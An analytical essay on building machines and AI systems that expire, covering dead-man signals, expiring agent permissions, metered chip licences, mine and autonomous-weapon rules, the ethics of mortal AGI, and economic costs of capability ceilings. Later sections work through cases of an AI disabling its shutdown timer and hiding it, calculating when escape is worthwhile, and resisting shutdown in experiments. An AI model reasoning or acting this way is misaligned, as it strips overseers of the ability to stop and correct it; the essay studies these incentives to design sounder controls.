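In *Apoptotic Robotics* (2011), Roy Sterritt, a computer scientist at the University of Ulster, proposed a general design for such limits based on apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of living cells. Whenever a cell divides, it receives a signal to destroy itself, and it survives only because "stay alive" signals keep overriding that one. This guards against tumours, which form when a cell cannot stop dividing. It also removes cells that end up in the wrong place. For example, a cut can push skin cells into muscle, where they usually destroy themselves instead of growing.

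Apoptosis is also tidy. The cell shrinks and breaks into wrapped fragments that other cells consume, whereas a cell that dies from an injury leaks toxic substances. The equivalent for a robot would be to put down its load and park instead of stopping in the middle of a road.

Sterritt calls a design strong if the machine stops unless it keeps receiving a stay-alive signal, and weak if the machine stops when it receives a termination signal. He found that most earlier work on the idea was of the weak type. He prefers the strong type for three reasons:

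- A termination signal may never arrive. If a software agent carrying password updates ends up on a hostile computer, that computer can block the signal.
- A robot that learns may learn to ignore the signal.
- A machine cannot always detect its own faults, because its sensors may miss them or its learned behaviour may hide them. The decision to let it continue should therefore come from outside.

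An old program can become dangerous without malfunctioning, as another of his examples shows. A university retired a server called omega.univ.edu and, a few years later, gave the name to a new computer. Email began to arrive, much of it three years old, because other machines had been holding it until the server came back. A software agent stranded in the same way could have used valid credentials to install an outdated upgrade and bring down the network. Nobody would have known that it was still waiting and needed a termination signal.

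Sterritt also applies the design to a NASA concept for exploring asteroids with a swarm of small spacecraft. If a "worker" craft suffered damage or started to disrupt the others, a "ruler" craft would withdraw the worker's stay-alive signal, and another worker would take over its job. He accepts that death by default is too drastic for some machines, which could sleep instead, and that a termination signal is sometimes enough.

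The two designs fail in opposite ways:

| Situation | Strong design | Weak design |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty robot loses contact | It stops when its time runs out | It keeps running |
| A healthy robot loses contact | It stops anyway | It keeps running |
| An attacker blocks signals | The attacker can stop the robot | The attacker can keep it running |
| An attacker forges signals | The attacker can keep it running | The attacker can stop the robot |
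| Nobody notices a fault, and any renewals are automatic | It keeps running | It keeps running |

The last row matters because, if a server renews every robot without checking anything, the strong design protects people only from robots that have lost contact. Somebody has to decide what a robot must show before the server renews it for another day.

Sterritt's paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. His point about learning also applies to his own design, since a robot that could learn to ignore a termination signal might learn to ignore a missing stay-alive signal. The strong design is better only if the timer sits in hardware that the robot's software cannot change. Sterritt also mentions growing evidence of a similar failure in biology, where some cancers seem to arise because cells fail to die on time.

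### Permissions for software agents

Software companies already use credentials that expire, such as a login that ends after an hour. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends this to AI agents that pass work to one another. Each permission covers one operation on one resource, under stated conditions, for a limited time. An agent can pass on only permissions it has, and it can shorten their time limits but not extend them.

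Suppose an employee gives a planning agent access to a customer database until 5 p.m. At 4.30 the planner hands part of the job to a second agent and offers it an hour's access. The second agent still loses access at 5 p.m., because the system checks every link in the chain each time an agent acts:

Permission ends = earliest expiry time in the chain

Without this rule, agents could extend a permission indefinitely by passing it back and forth, gaining another hour each time. Tallam also forbids permissions with no end date. For a long job, a controller has to renew the permission at intervals, and the system records each renewal.

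Permissions that expire quickly limit the damage from a theft. Someone who steals an eight-hour credential at a random moment has four hours to use it on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute one. This holds only if the thief cannot renew it. Expiry also does not undo earlier actions, and Tallam notes that nobody can unsend an email. An agent that loses its permission halfway through a job may leave steps unfinished, such as paying for an order but not recording it. The design therefore includes ways to reverse completed steps where possible.

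Tallam tested the core of the system, which enforced the limits on delegated permissions in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. The tests did not include live agents in a working company. The system controls only actions that pass through it, so the time limit would not stop an agent that found another route to the database.

### Chips that need a new licence

Aguirre's metered licences would instead put the limit in the chips, which would need new permission after a set amount of computation. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he points out that if each licence covers only a little computation, the user needs an almost continuous supply. By default, the company that sold the chips would be the "governor" that issues the licences, though a regulator could take the role.

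Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that lets it prove its identity and accept only genuine licences. Aguirre cites precedents such as Apple's remote locking of stolen devices, and says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. He may be optimistic about some of the features he wants, since in 2025 Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of a chip that securely reports its location.

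Metering chips deals well with the problem of copying, because every copy of a model needs chips to run. A company with a thousand copies of an expired model could be unable to run any of them. But metering works only if nearly all sufficiently powerful chips have meters. Developers could move a model to older chips without meters, and a small model might run on an ordinary computer.

Aguirre suggests measuring a licence in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a licence for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would last one day at full speed and ten days at a tenth of that speed. A user who expected to be refused a new licence could also save licences for later. A governor who wants to be sure when a model will stop therefore needs to put an expiry date on the licence as well.

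### How long could a machine run after a refusal?

Suppose a delivery robot receives a permission that lasts 24 hours. Every six hours, it requests a new one to replace the old one. It needs up to 30 minutes to reach a safe place and park.

The robot stops between 18.5 and 24.5 hours after the controller decides to stop renewing its permission. If the robot has just received a new permission, it can run for another 24 hours and then take 30 minutes to park. If it is about to make its next request, it has only 18 hours left, plus the 30 minutes to park. In either case, it has at most 18.5 hours after the first refused request.

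The old permission has to outlast the request, or a brief loss of signal would stop the robot. An outage that starts just as a request is due finds the robot with 18 hours left, so any outage shorter than that will stop no robots. In general:

Longest run after the decision = length of permission + time to stop safely

Longest harmless outage = length of permission − renewal interval

| Permission lasts | Robot requests renewal every | Longest harmless outage | Longest run after the decision |
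|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 24.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 24.5 hours |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 40 minutes |

More frequent requests help the robot keep working through an outage, but they don't make it stop any sooner. Only a shorter permission does that, and it also makes outages more disruptive. No setting lets a robot work through an 18-hour outage and also guarantees that it will stop within an hour.

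The right balance depends on how fast the machine can do harm. A day's delay may be acceptable for a slow delivery robot that people can also stop by hand, but it would be far too long for a software agent that could copy itself to another company's computers in minutes.

Tallam's rule that no permission can outlast its parent matters here too. Suppose a regulator licenses the robot's operator for a week at a time, then stops renewing. Without the rule, the operator could issue a 24-hour permission a minute before its own licence ran out, and the robot would keep working until almost eight days after the last renewal. The rule means the robot has to start parking after seven days.

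These figures hold only if the robot's clock is right. An owner who could turn the clock back could keep the robot from ever reaching its expiry date, so the timer needs a clock that the owner can't reset.

### Mines that must destroy themselves

Since the 1990s, international law has required some weapons to expire. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments adopted in 1996, sets rules for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it stop working when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

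If 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in at most 1% of those cases, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Neither mechanism has to be extremely reliable, as long as the same fault doesn't disable both. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar features only "to the extent feasible" and sets no figures.

Self-destructing mines have failed more often in the field than their makers predicted. US forces used about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, according to a 2002 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The Pentagon's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 implied about 12 duds, but a clearance company reported finding nearly 2,000 in just one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors. That would mean at least 1.7% of all the mines failed. The protocol's 10% limit is lenient enough to allow that rate.

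Many of those duds may have had dead batteries and no longer worked as mines, but they still contained explosives, so clearance workers had to treat each one as live. Israel's M85 bomblets, small explosives that scatter from a larger shell, had a similar record. They had self-destruct fuses, and makers and armies had put their failure rate at around 1% or less, but researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity, estimated that about 10% failed in Lebanon in 2006.

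Most governments eventually decided that expiry wasn't enough. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines whether or not they destroy themselves, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Robots are easier to inspect than scattered mines, so their timers might fail less often. But a 1.7% failure rate would still leave 17,000 of a million retired robots working. A regulator should therefore test expiry on machines that have spent years in dust, heat and rain, and require a backup that works differently from the main timer.

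### Time limits for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that governments limit how long such weapons operate, as well as the area and scale of their use, partly so that a person could exercise judgement over each specific attack. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and repeats the call for such limits on the rest.

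The time limit would apply to each mission, not to the weapon's whole service life. A commander launching a weapon knows roughly what is in the area now, but less about what will be there in six hours. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. The ICRC uses it to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The example is also a good argument for short missions, because the longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is to hit the bus after the troops have left.

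Armies already follow some of these limits in practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) reports that armies use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that armies are loosening these limits.

Experts from the convention's member states have spent years working on possible rules. Their provisional draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed duration among the things states should limit. Under the draft, states should also ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "and/or" would have allowed a design that is weak in Sterritt's terms, because a remote off switch would have been enough. This gap is serious because armies want autonomous weapons partly for their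 ability to keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, and the same jamming would block an order to stop. The draft also set no maximum duration or failure rate, so it would have been much harder to enforce than the mine rules.

Governments then weakened the text. They agreed on a non-binding version in early September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that governments had substantially diluted the text in the last hours. Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting later that month that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were missing, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December wording is therefore better evidence of what negotiators have considered than of what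 they will adopt.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately, as 163 states had urged in a UN vote the month before. Any legal limit on how long these weapons' missions can last is therefore probably at least two years away.

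### Lost signals and mass stoppages

Whether a machine can safely stop when it loses its signal depends on what it does. A warehouse robot can usually park. Morabito and Tatipamula describe an insulin pump that measures a patient's glucose and adjusts the dose by itself. Switching it off because a hospital's network had failed could kill the patient. Such a machine needs a reduced mode for when its permission to adapt expires. The pump might keep delivering insulin on a simple fixed programme and sound an alarm to call a nurse.

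If a renewal server fails, every machine that depends on it may stop. Baidu's stalled robotaxis in Wuhan showed how disruptive a shared fault can be, and an expiry system could cause another. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson equipment accidentally cut off mobile data for around 30 million users of the British network O2. Morabito and Tatipamula list expired certificates among the reasons that owners abandoned earlier generations of connected devices.

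Spreading out the renewals would help a little. In the delivery-robot example, if the robots renewed at different times and the server failed, the first would stop after 18 hours, half would have stopped by 21 hours, and the last would stop after 24. This would give engineers some warning, but it wouldn't help if they couldn't repair the server within a day. Several independent servers would be better, as long as they don't share software that could fail on all of them at once.

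A deliberate attack is more worrying, because an enemy that blocked the renewal servers could stop a country's delivery vehicles, hospital robots and factories without touching any of them. Longer permissions would give the country more time to respond, but would also let a dangerous machine run for longer. Governments might reasonably give essential services longer permissions and keep people nearby who can switch off the machines.

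### Stolen keys and uncooperative owners

A thief who stole the key that signs renewals could keep dangerous machines running after the regulator had refused to renew them. Aguirre suggests, in a footnote, that chips could require signatures from several governors. This would let governments share control and would protect against theft. If a renewal needed any three of five signatures, a thief would have to steal three keys, and the machines could keep running even if two governors lost theirs. Requiring all five would make theft harder, but any one governor could then stop every machine, by accident or to put pressure on the others. The signing keys should also expire, so a stolen one eventually becomes useless.

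Owners are probably the biggest problem, because they have the machine and a reason to keep it running. A robot that still works on its expiry date may be worth thousands of dollars to its owner. American farmers have already installed unofficial software on tractors to get around manufacturers' repair locks, and robot owners could do the same to get around a timer. Someone who runs an open-weight model on unmetered chips can simply delete the date check, because they control the software.

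Tamper-resistant hardware would make a limit harder to disable, but one person who finds a method can sell it to thousands of others. It is safer to rely on checks by people who gain nothing from the machine's continued use. Insurers could refuse to cover an expired robot, charging station operators could refuse to charge it, and repair shops could report it. These checks would be hard to avoid for robotaxis, which work in public and need charging and insurance. A robot that never left a private factory with its own power supply could avoid nearly all of them, so a regulator would have to send inspectors.

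## Is it right or wise to build machines that expire?

Building a land mine to destroy itself doesn't wrong the mine, because it has no interests. If a machine did have interests, ending it on a fixed date might be closer to killing than to scrapping equipment. A machine that knew about the date might also behave differently because of it, and could become more dangerous.

### If the machine matters morally

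In *Synthesizing Methuselah* (2023), Gibson, a bioethicist at the University of Texas Medical Branch, asks whether designers who could build an ageless AGI should make it mortal instead. Gibson imagines code that irreversibly shuts the machine down after a set time or number of tasks. Without this code, the machine could still die from damage or lack of power, but not from old age.

He assumes that the AGI is a new conscious being that matters as much as a person, and most of his argument depends on this. A machine with no experiences or interests loses nothing when it stops, so his main objection to a timer would not apply to it.

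*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a model's retirement can feel like the death of a loved one to users who regard their AI companion as a person. This is a good reason to give users plenty of notice and let them keep their records, but not much of a reason to keep a dangerous machine running.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016), a computer scientist who writes about ethics, disagrees with Gibson's starting point. Bryson argues that because people design both the machines and the moral rules for treating them, they should not build AI to which they would have obligations. In particular, they should not build machines that fear injury or extinction. An expiry date would then be harmless, because nobody would have built the machine to care about continuing.

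Her advice was easier to follow in 2016. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people who feared death, so developers no longer choose a machine's motives one at a time. They may build something that matters morally without intending to or knowing it.

*The Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes two mistakes people could make with a machine whose moral status is uncertain. If they treat it as a person, they may sacrifice real human interests for something that has no interests, and if they don't, they may do it a terrible wrong. A rule on machine lifespans would have to allow for both mistakes.

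### Does a timer harm anyone?

One defence of the timer draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose parents choose a deaf embryo instead of a hearing one. The deaf child can't complain that they made her worse off, because she would not otherwise exist. But if they alter an embryo to make the child deaf, they have arguably harmed her.

Gibson thinks that adding a timer to an AGI is like altering an embryo. Designers could finish the AGI's code and add the timer before switching it on, and it would still be the same AGI, just as it would if they changed the colour of its display. In case the timer does create a different being, he falls back on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life. Designers would then have to ask whether a mortal or an ageless machine would have a better life.

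This fallback is much weaker, because a designer who chose the mortal machine would have harmed nobody in particular. Public safety could more easily justify that choice. The company might also never have built the machine without a timer, perhaps because a regulator would have refused permission. The machine could then have had only a short life or none, even if the timer was added after the code was finished.

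Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reject a similar excuse. They imagine a robot with human-level intelligence and feelings that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to parents who painlessly kill their son when he turns nine so they can buy a boat. The parents argue that he has nothing to resent, since they would never have had him if they had expected to support him until he was 18.

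Giving a machine a good life doesn't give its creator permission to end it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) make the more general point that benefiting someone doesn't make it acceptable to wrong them. They quote Schwitzgebel's remark that someone who has helped a colleague get a large pay rise still wrongs her by punching her in the nose.

These examples count more strongly against an owner who refuses to renew a machine's permission than against a designer who fixes an expiry date in advance, because the parents killed a child who already existed. The designer is more like a couple who have a child knowing that a genetic condition will shorten its life, which many people consider permissible. But unlike the couple, who can't remove the condition, the designer could leave out the timer.

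### How much does the machine lose?

Gibson mainly objects that a timer causes a death that didn't have to happen. He compares it to altering an embryo so that a person lives 40 years instead of 80, and considers the timer worse because the machine's life would otherwise have no limit.

That comparison seems wrong because it implies that a million-year timer does more harm than halving a human life. No real machine would last forever. Suppose an ageless machine had a 5% chance of ending at the close of each year because of an accident, a war or a lack of money. It would last 20 years on average. A 50-year timer would reduce that to about 18.5 years, and a four-year timer would reduce it to about 3.7. Gibson's objection is therefore much stronger against a four-year lifespan, like that of the replicants in *Blade Runner*, than against a long one.

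Some writers think endless life would be a misfortune. Gibson discusses the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who argued that people who never died could postpone everything, and the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought they would eventually run out of reasons to live. Williams's example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who takes a potion to stay alive and becomes hopelessly bored.

Gibson replies that designers don't have to build a machine that procrastinates or gets bored. He accepts that a perfect memory could make boredom worse, because the machine could never enjoy an old experience as if it were new without deleting its record of it. His better reply is that a bored machine could end its own life or ask somebody to help. Williams's argument about boredom therefore supports giving machines a way to stop, but not choosing the date for them.

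### Unequal lives and endless duties

If a company charged more for ageless machines than for short-lived ones, the lifespans of beings of equal worth would depend on what customers could afford. Gibson considers this patently immoral. But he also sees problems with treating every machine alike. If all were ageless, their growing population would compete for electricity and metals, while putting a timer in every machine might amount to genocide.

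Gibson's comparison with genocide is the weakest part of his case. He admits that the Genocide Convention may not cover machines, and the Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, which a government that let new machines replace the old ones would not have. His views on equality could even support a timer. He writes that, other things being equal, either all people deserve immortality or none do. If so, it also seems unfair for ageless machines to live among mortal humans, and an 80-year limit would treat the two more equally than no limit.

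He also worries that creating an ageless machine would create a duty that never ends. He argues that if a machine matters morally, people should supply it with power and repairs for as long as it lasts, just as they should save someone from starving. An expiry timer would end that duty.

A duty to keep a robot running indefinitely can be inexpensive to meet. Schwitzgebel and Garza's robot needs $120 a year, which a $4,000 fund earning 3% a year after inflation would cover indefinitely. A law could require the builder to set up the fund before switching the robot on. Funds for a million such robots would total $4 billion, so the duty is a better argument for limiting how many machines people create than for limiting how long each one lasts.

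### Why prudence isn't enough for Gibson

Human dictators eventually die, but an ageless AGI that seized power might rule forever. Gibson considers this unlikely, but thinks a timer that shuts the AGI down would be a useful extra safeguard if the others failed. He admits that the AGI might remove the timer, copy itself or build ageless successors, and that the timer would also end a benevolent machine. He still thinks it is more prudent to give AGI a limited lifespan.

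He nevertheless concludes that designers should not impose it, because the strongest reasons for a timer serve people and not the machine. This seems too quick, since other people's interests can justify serious restrictions on someone who has done nothing wrong, as when a government quarantines a traveller.

Bradley and Saad's better objection is that a machine's creators can't easily plead self-defence. They compare destroying a machine that poses no immediate threat to assassinating innocent scientists whose skills could cause a catastrophe. The machine may be far more dangerous than any scientist, but only because its creators chose to build it.

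That is a strong argument against the company, but its neighbours had no part in the decision and still need protection. They could reasonably demand a limit if nothing milder would keep them safe. The best way to avoid the conflict is to follow Bryson and not build a machine that both matters morally and needs a timer.

### Stopping a machine without deleting it

Under a milder limit, the machine's permission to act would expire, but its software and memory would stay in storage so that someone could restart it if it later proved safe. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

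It is unclear whether a restored machine would be the same individual. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical ones. Ten minutes later, someone kills one of the five. To them, this seems less tragic than the death of a unique being. *Eigenism* (2026) treats identity as a matter of degree, which would make it easier to see shutting down 999 of 1,000 temporary copies as less than 999 deaths. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), by contrast, describes a theory in which restoring a saved state could end one conscious being and start another, even if the new one had all the old one's memories.

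Bradley and Saad add that each backup may be another being that someone eventually destroys. Even so, storage seems better than deletion, because people can correct a mistake later. But a faithful backup would also preserve any dangerous plan the system had, so a regulator would have to examine the stored copy before anyone ran it again.

Designers could also try to make a machine that welcomes its end. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft that joyfully plunges into the Sun to collect data. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, especially worry about the temptation to build human-level AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators. The machine's consent gives little reassurance, because it was trained to consent before it could agree to that training. Bryson suggests building machines that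 are indifferent to their end, which seems less objectionable than building ones that long for it.

### Rewards decide whether a machine wants to continue

How a machine values its own end also affects how safe it is. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and can take no more actions. They prove that, for an idealised agent that maximises its expected total reward, death is equivalent to a state with zero reward forever.

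If death gives an agent zero reward and all its other rewards are positive, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If its other rewards are all negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent kills itself as soon as it can.

Suppose a machine has three days left on its timer and earns a reward of 0.6 a day for doing its job. It could disable the timer and run for ten days, but would earn only 0.5 a day because it would spend some time hiding what it had done. It could also switch itself off immediately. The last two columns show what happens if the designers subtract 1 from every daily reward.

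| Choice | Days of work | Reward per day | Total | Reward per day after subtracting 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off now | 0 | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Work until the timer runs out | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Disable the timer | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 | −5.0 |

The machine disables the timer if its rewards are positive and switches itself off at once if they are negative. Subtracting 1 from each day's reward changes its choice only because the options keep it running for different lengths of time. If every option led to ten days of work, the subtraction would lower every total by 10 and the choice would stay the same.

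Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They warn that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. It might threaten people to make them shut it down, for example, or drive its robot body off a bridge. If its rewards corresponded to feelings, its designers would also have created a being that felt bad every day.

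A reward for stopping on schedule might work better. In the example, any final reward above 3.2 would bring the machine's total above 5.0, so it would work until its timer ran out. But if it could escape for 100 days instead of ten, the final reward would have to exceed 48.2. Designers would then need to know how long the machine could evade them, which is hard to predict for a very capable system.

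The theorems describe agents that no computer can run. Developers use rewards to train language models, but a finished model does not normally collect rewards while it works, so nobody can make it accept its end simply by subtracting 1 from its rewards. The theorems are still useful because they show that ordinary rewards for doing a job can produce a wish to survive that nobody intended.

### Short plans and last chances

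The best strategic argument for giving a machine a known end date is that, if it cares only about what happens while it runs, it has no reason to pursue a plan that would succeed after it stops. A four-year limit would make a five-year plan to seize power pointless for such a machine.

A fixed lifespan fails to limit a machine's plans if the machine cares about results that outlast it, as people do when they write wills. Such a machine might leave instructions for its successor. *Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) describes a simulation in which simple learning programs saw others die and could then make a sacrifice to provide for a successor. They did so at a rate of about 0.95 if they faced the same irreversible loss, but only about 0.05 if they could be copied. These programs were far simpler than today's AI models, but the result suggests that permanent expiry could encourage a machine to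 pass on its plans.

A fixed date also makes threats less effective as it approaches. Suppose a machine values each day of running equally. A successful escape would give it 1,000 extra days, while a failed attempt would end it immediately. If it has R days left, escape is worth trying when:

Chance of success > R / (R + 1,000)

| Days left | Smallest chance of success that makes escape worthwhile |
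|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 1% |

With ten days left to run, the machine has so little to lose that even an attempt that will probably fail makes sense. Like the weakening side in Goldstein's bargaining model, it has a reason to act before it loses the chance.

Liu also tested how a leading language model played a repeated game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Players who know which round is last can betray each other in it without fear of retaliation. The model had a strong tendency to do this, with an effect of about 0.89, compared with 0.16 for a simple learning program. The effect fell to zero when Liu removed the game's name and used neutral labels for the actions. Liu concludes that the model recognised a famous game rather than working out the incentive for itself. The experiment had only three repetitions, so it is weak evidence about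 how a model would treat its own expiry.

In shutdown experiments, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often after researchers told them they would never run again, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026). Keeping a stored copy might therefore make a machine less likely to resist, as well as being kinder if it has interests. That depends on what the machine regards as itself. *Eigenism* points out that an AI that identified only with its running process might treat even a move to another server as death.

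A renewable permission gives the machine more to lose. If the machine in the example had ten days left but expected good behaviour to earn it another 1,000, it would gain nothing extra by escaping and so would have no reason to take the risk. This works only if the people who renew permissions can tell whether the machine is behaving well or just pretending to.

Gibson also mentions a timer that the machine can't detect. It would give the machine no deadline to plan around, but it wouldn't discourage long plans either. Martin and colleagues prove that an idealised agent that has to learn about its environment grows more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, whatever the true danger. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a hidden timer with a 10% chance of ending it each day. If it survives 20 days, it should put the chance that the timer exists at only about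 11%.

Unlike that idealised agent, a real machine could learn about its timer from what happened to others of the same model, or by reading the law that required it. Keeping the timer secret would then mean deceiving the machine, which Bradley and Saad count as a separate wrong if the machine matters morally.

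## What would the limits cost the economy?

A capability ceiling would probably cost the economy far more than a limit on robots, because AI models can help in almost every industry. The difference depends on what better models would add to the economy, and economists' estimates of that differ by a factor of more than ten. The cost of limiting robots is easier to estimate, because factories have used them for decades.

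### What better models would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. When machines make one task almost free, output rises only until the remaining tasks, the "weak links", hold it back. If AI could do a group of tasks without limit:

New output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

s is the share of GDP that the economy now spends on those tasks, and σ is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%. That 19% gain would grow to 50% if σ were 0.5 and to well over 200% if it were 0.75.

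These gains add up over decades, even though they look small for such large changes. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, productivity growth in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower. A permanent ceiling could similarly stop AI from taking on new tasks, although people would still find new uses for existing models. The 87% figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when.

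In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In a critical blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

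AI's recent progress suggests that models will be able to do more than the slow path assumes, but it is weaker evidence about how soon they will raise output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that computers have become about 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s, while US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

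Forecasts for the next decade also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in 2025 that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

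Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated how much time Claude saved in 100,000 conversations. It calculated that the models of that time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if everyone adopted them over ten years. This is especially relevant to a ceiling because it excludes gains from later models. In early 2026 the company reduced the estimate to roughly one point after allowing for tasks that Claude failed. The figure may still be too high, because Anthropic sells Claude and relied on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken a person.

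A ceiling on AI capabilities set at today's level would still let the economy gain from existing models. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, existing models add one percentage point as companies learn to use them, and better models would add another. The economy would then grow by 3% a year with the ceiling and 4% without it.

| Policy | Yearly growth | GDP after ten years (today = 100) | Loss compared with no ceiling |
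|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 4% | 148 | None |
| Three-year pause | 3% for three years, then 4% | 144 | 3% |
| Ten-year ceiling | 3% | 134 | 9% |
| Ten-year ban that also covers today's models | 2% | 122 | 18% |

In this example, banning today's models as well doubles the cost, which is a good reason to draft a ceiling carefully. The figures would be much smaller if AI added as little to the economy as Acemoglu estimates, and much larger if growth were to reach 30%.

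A ceiling could also cause a sudden drop in investment. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. This overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computers and the United States imports much of the equipment. But if companies cancelled data centres because they could no longer train larger models, construction workers and suppliers would lose work within months. The drop would be smaller if companies still needed the chips to serve customers.

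### Growth against the risk of extinction

In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. People should keep using the AI as long as:

Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth from AI ÷ yearly risk of extinction

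The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and get less out of each extra dollar. How quickly it rises depends on their risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption brings the same benefit however rich they are. If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption brings only a limited benefit.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
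|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and people should stop at once, whatever their risk aversion. Jones says he made up the two risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

His second model treats the danger as a single risk that people take when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

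| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

People with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept far more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and those extra years don't lose value as people get richer. The economic case against a ceiling therefore depends largely on how much AI would improve medicine.

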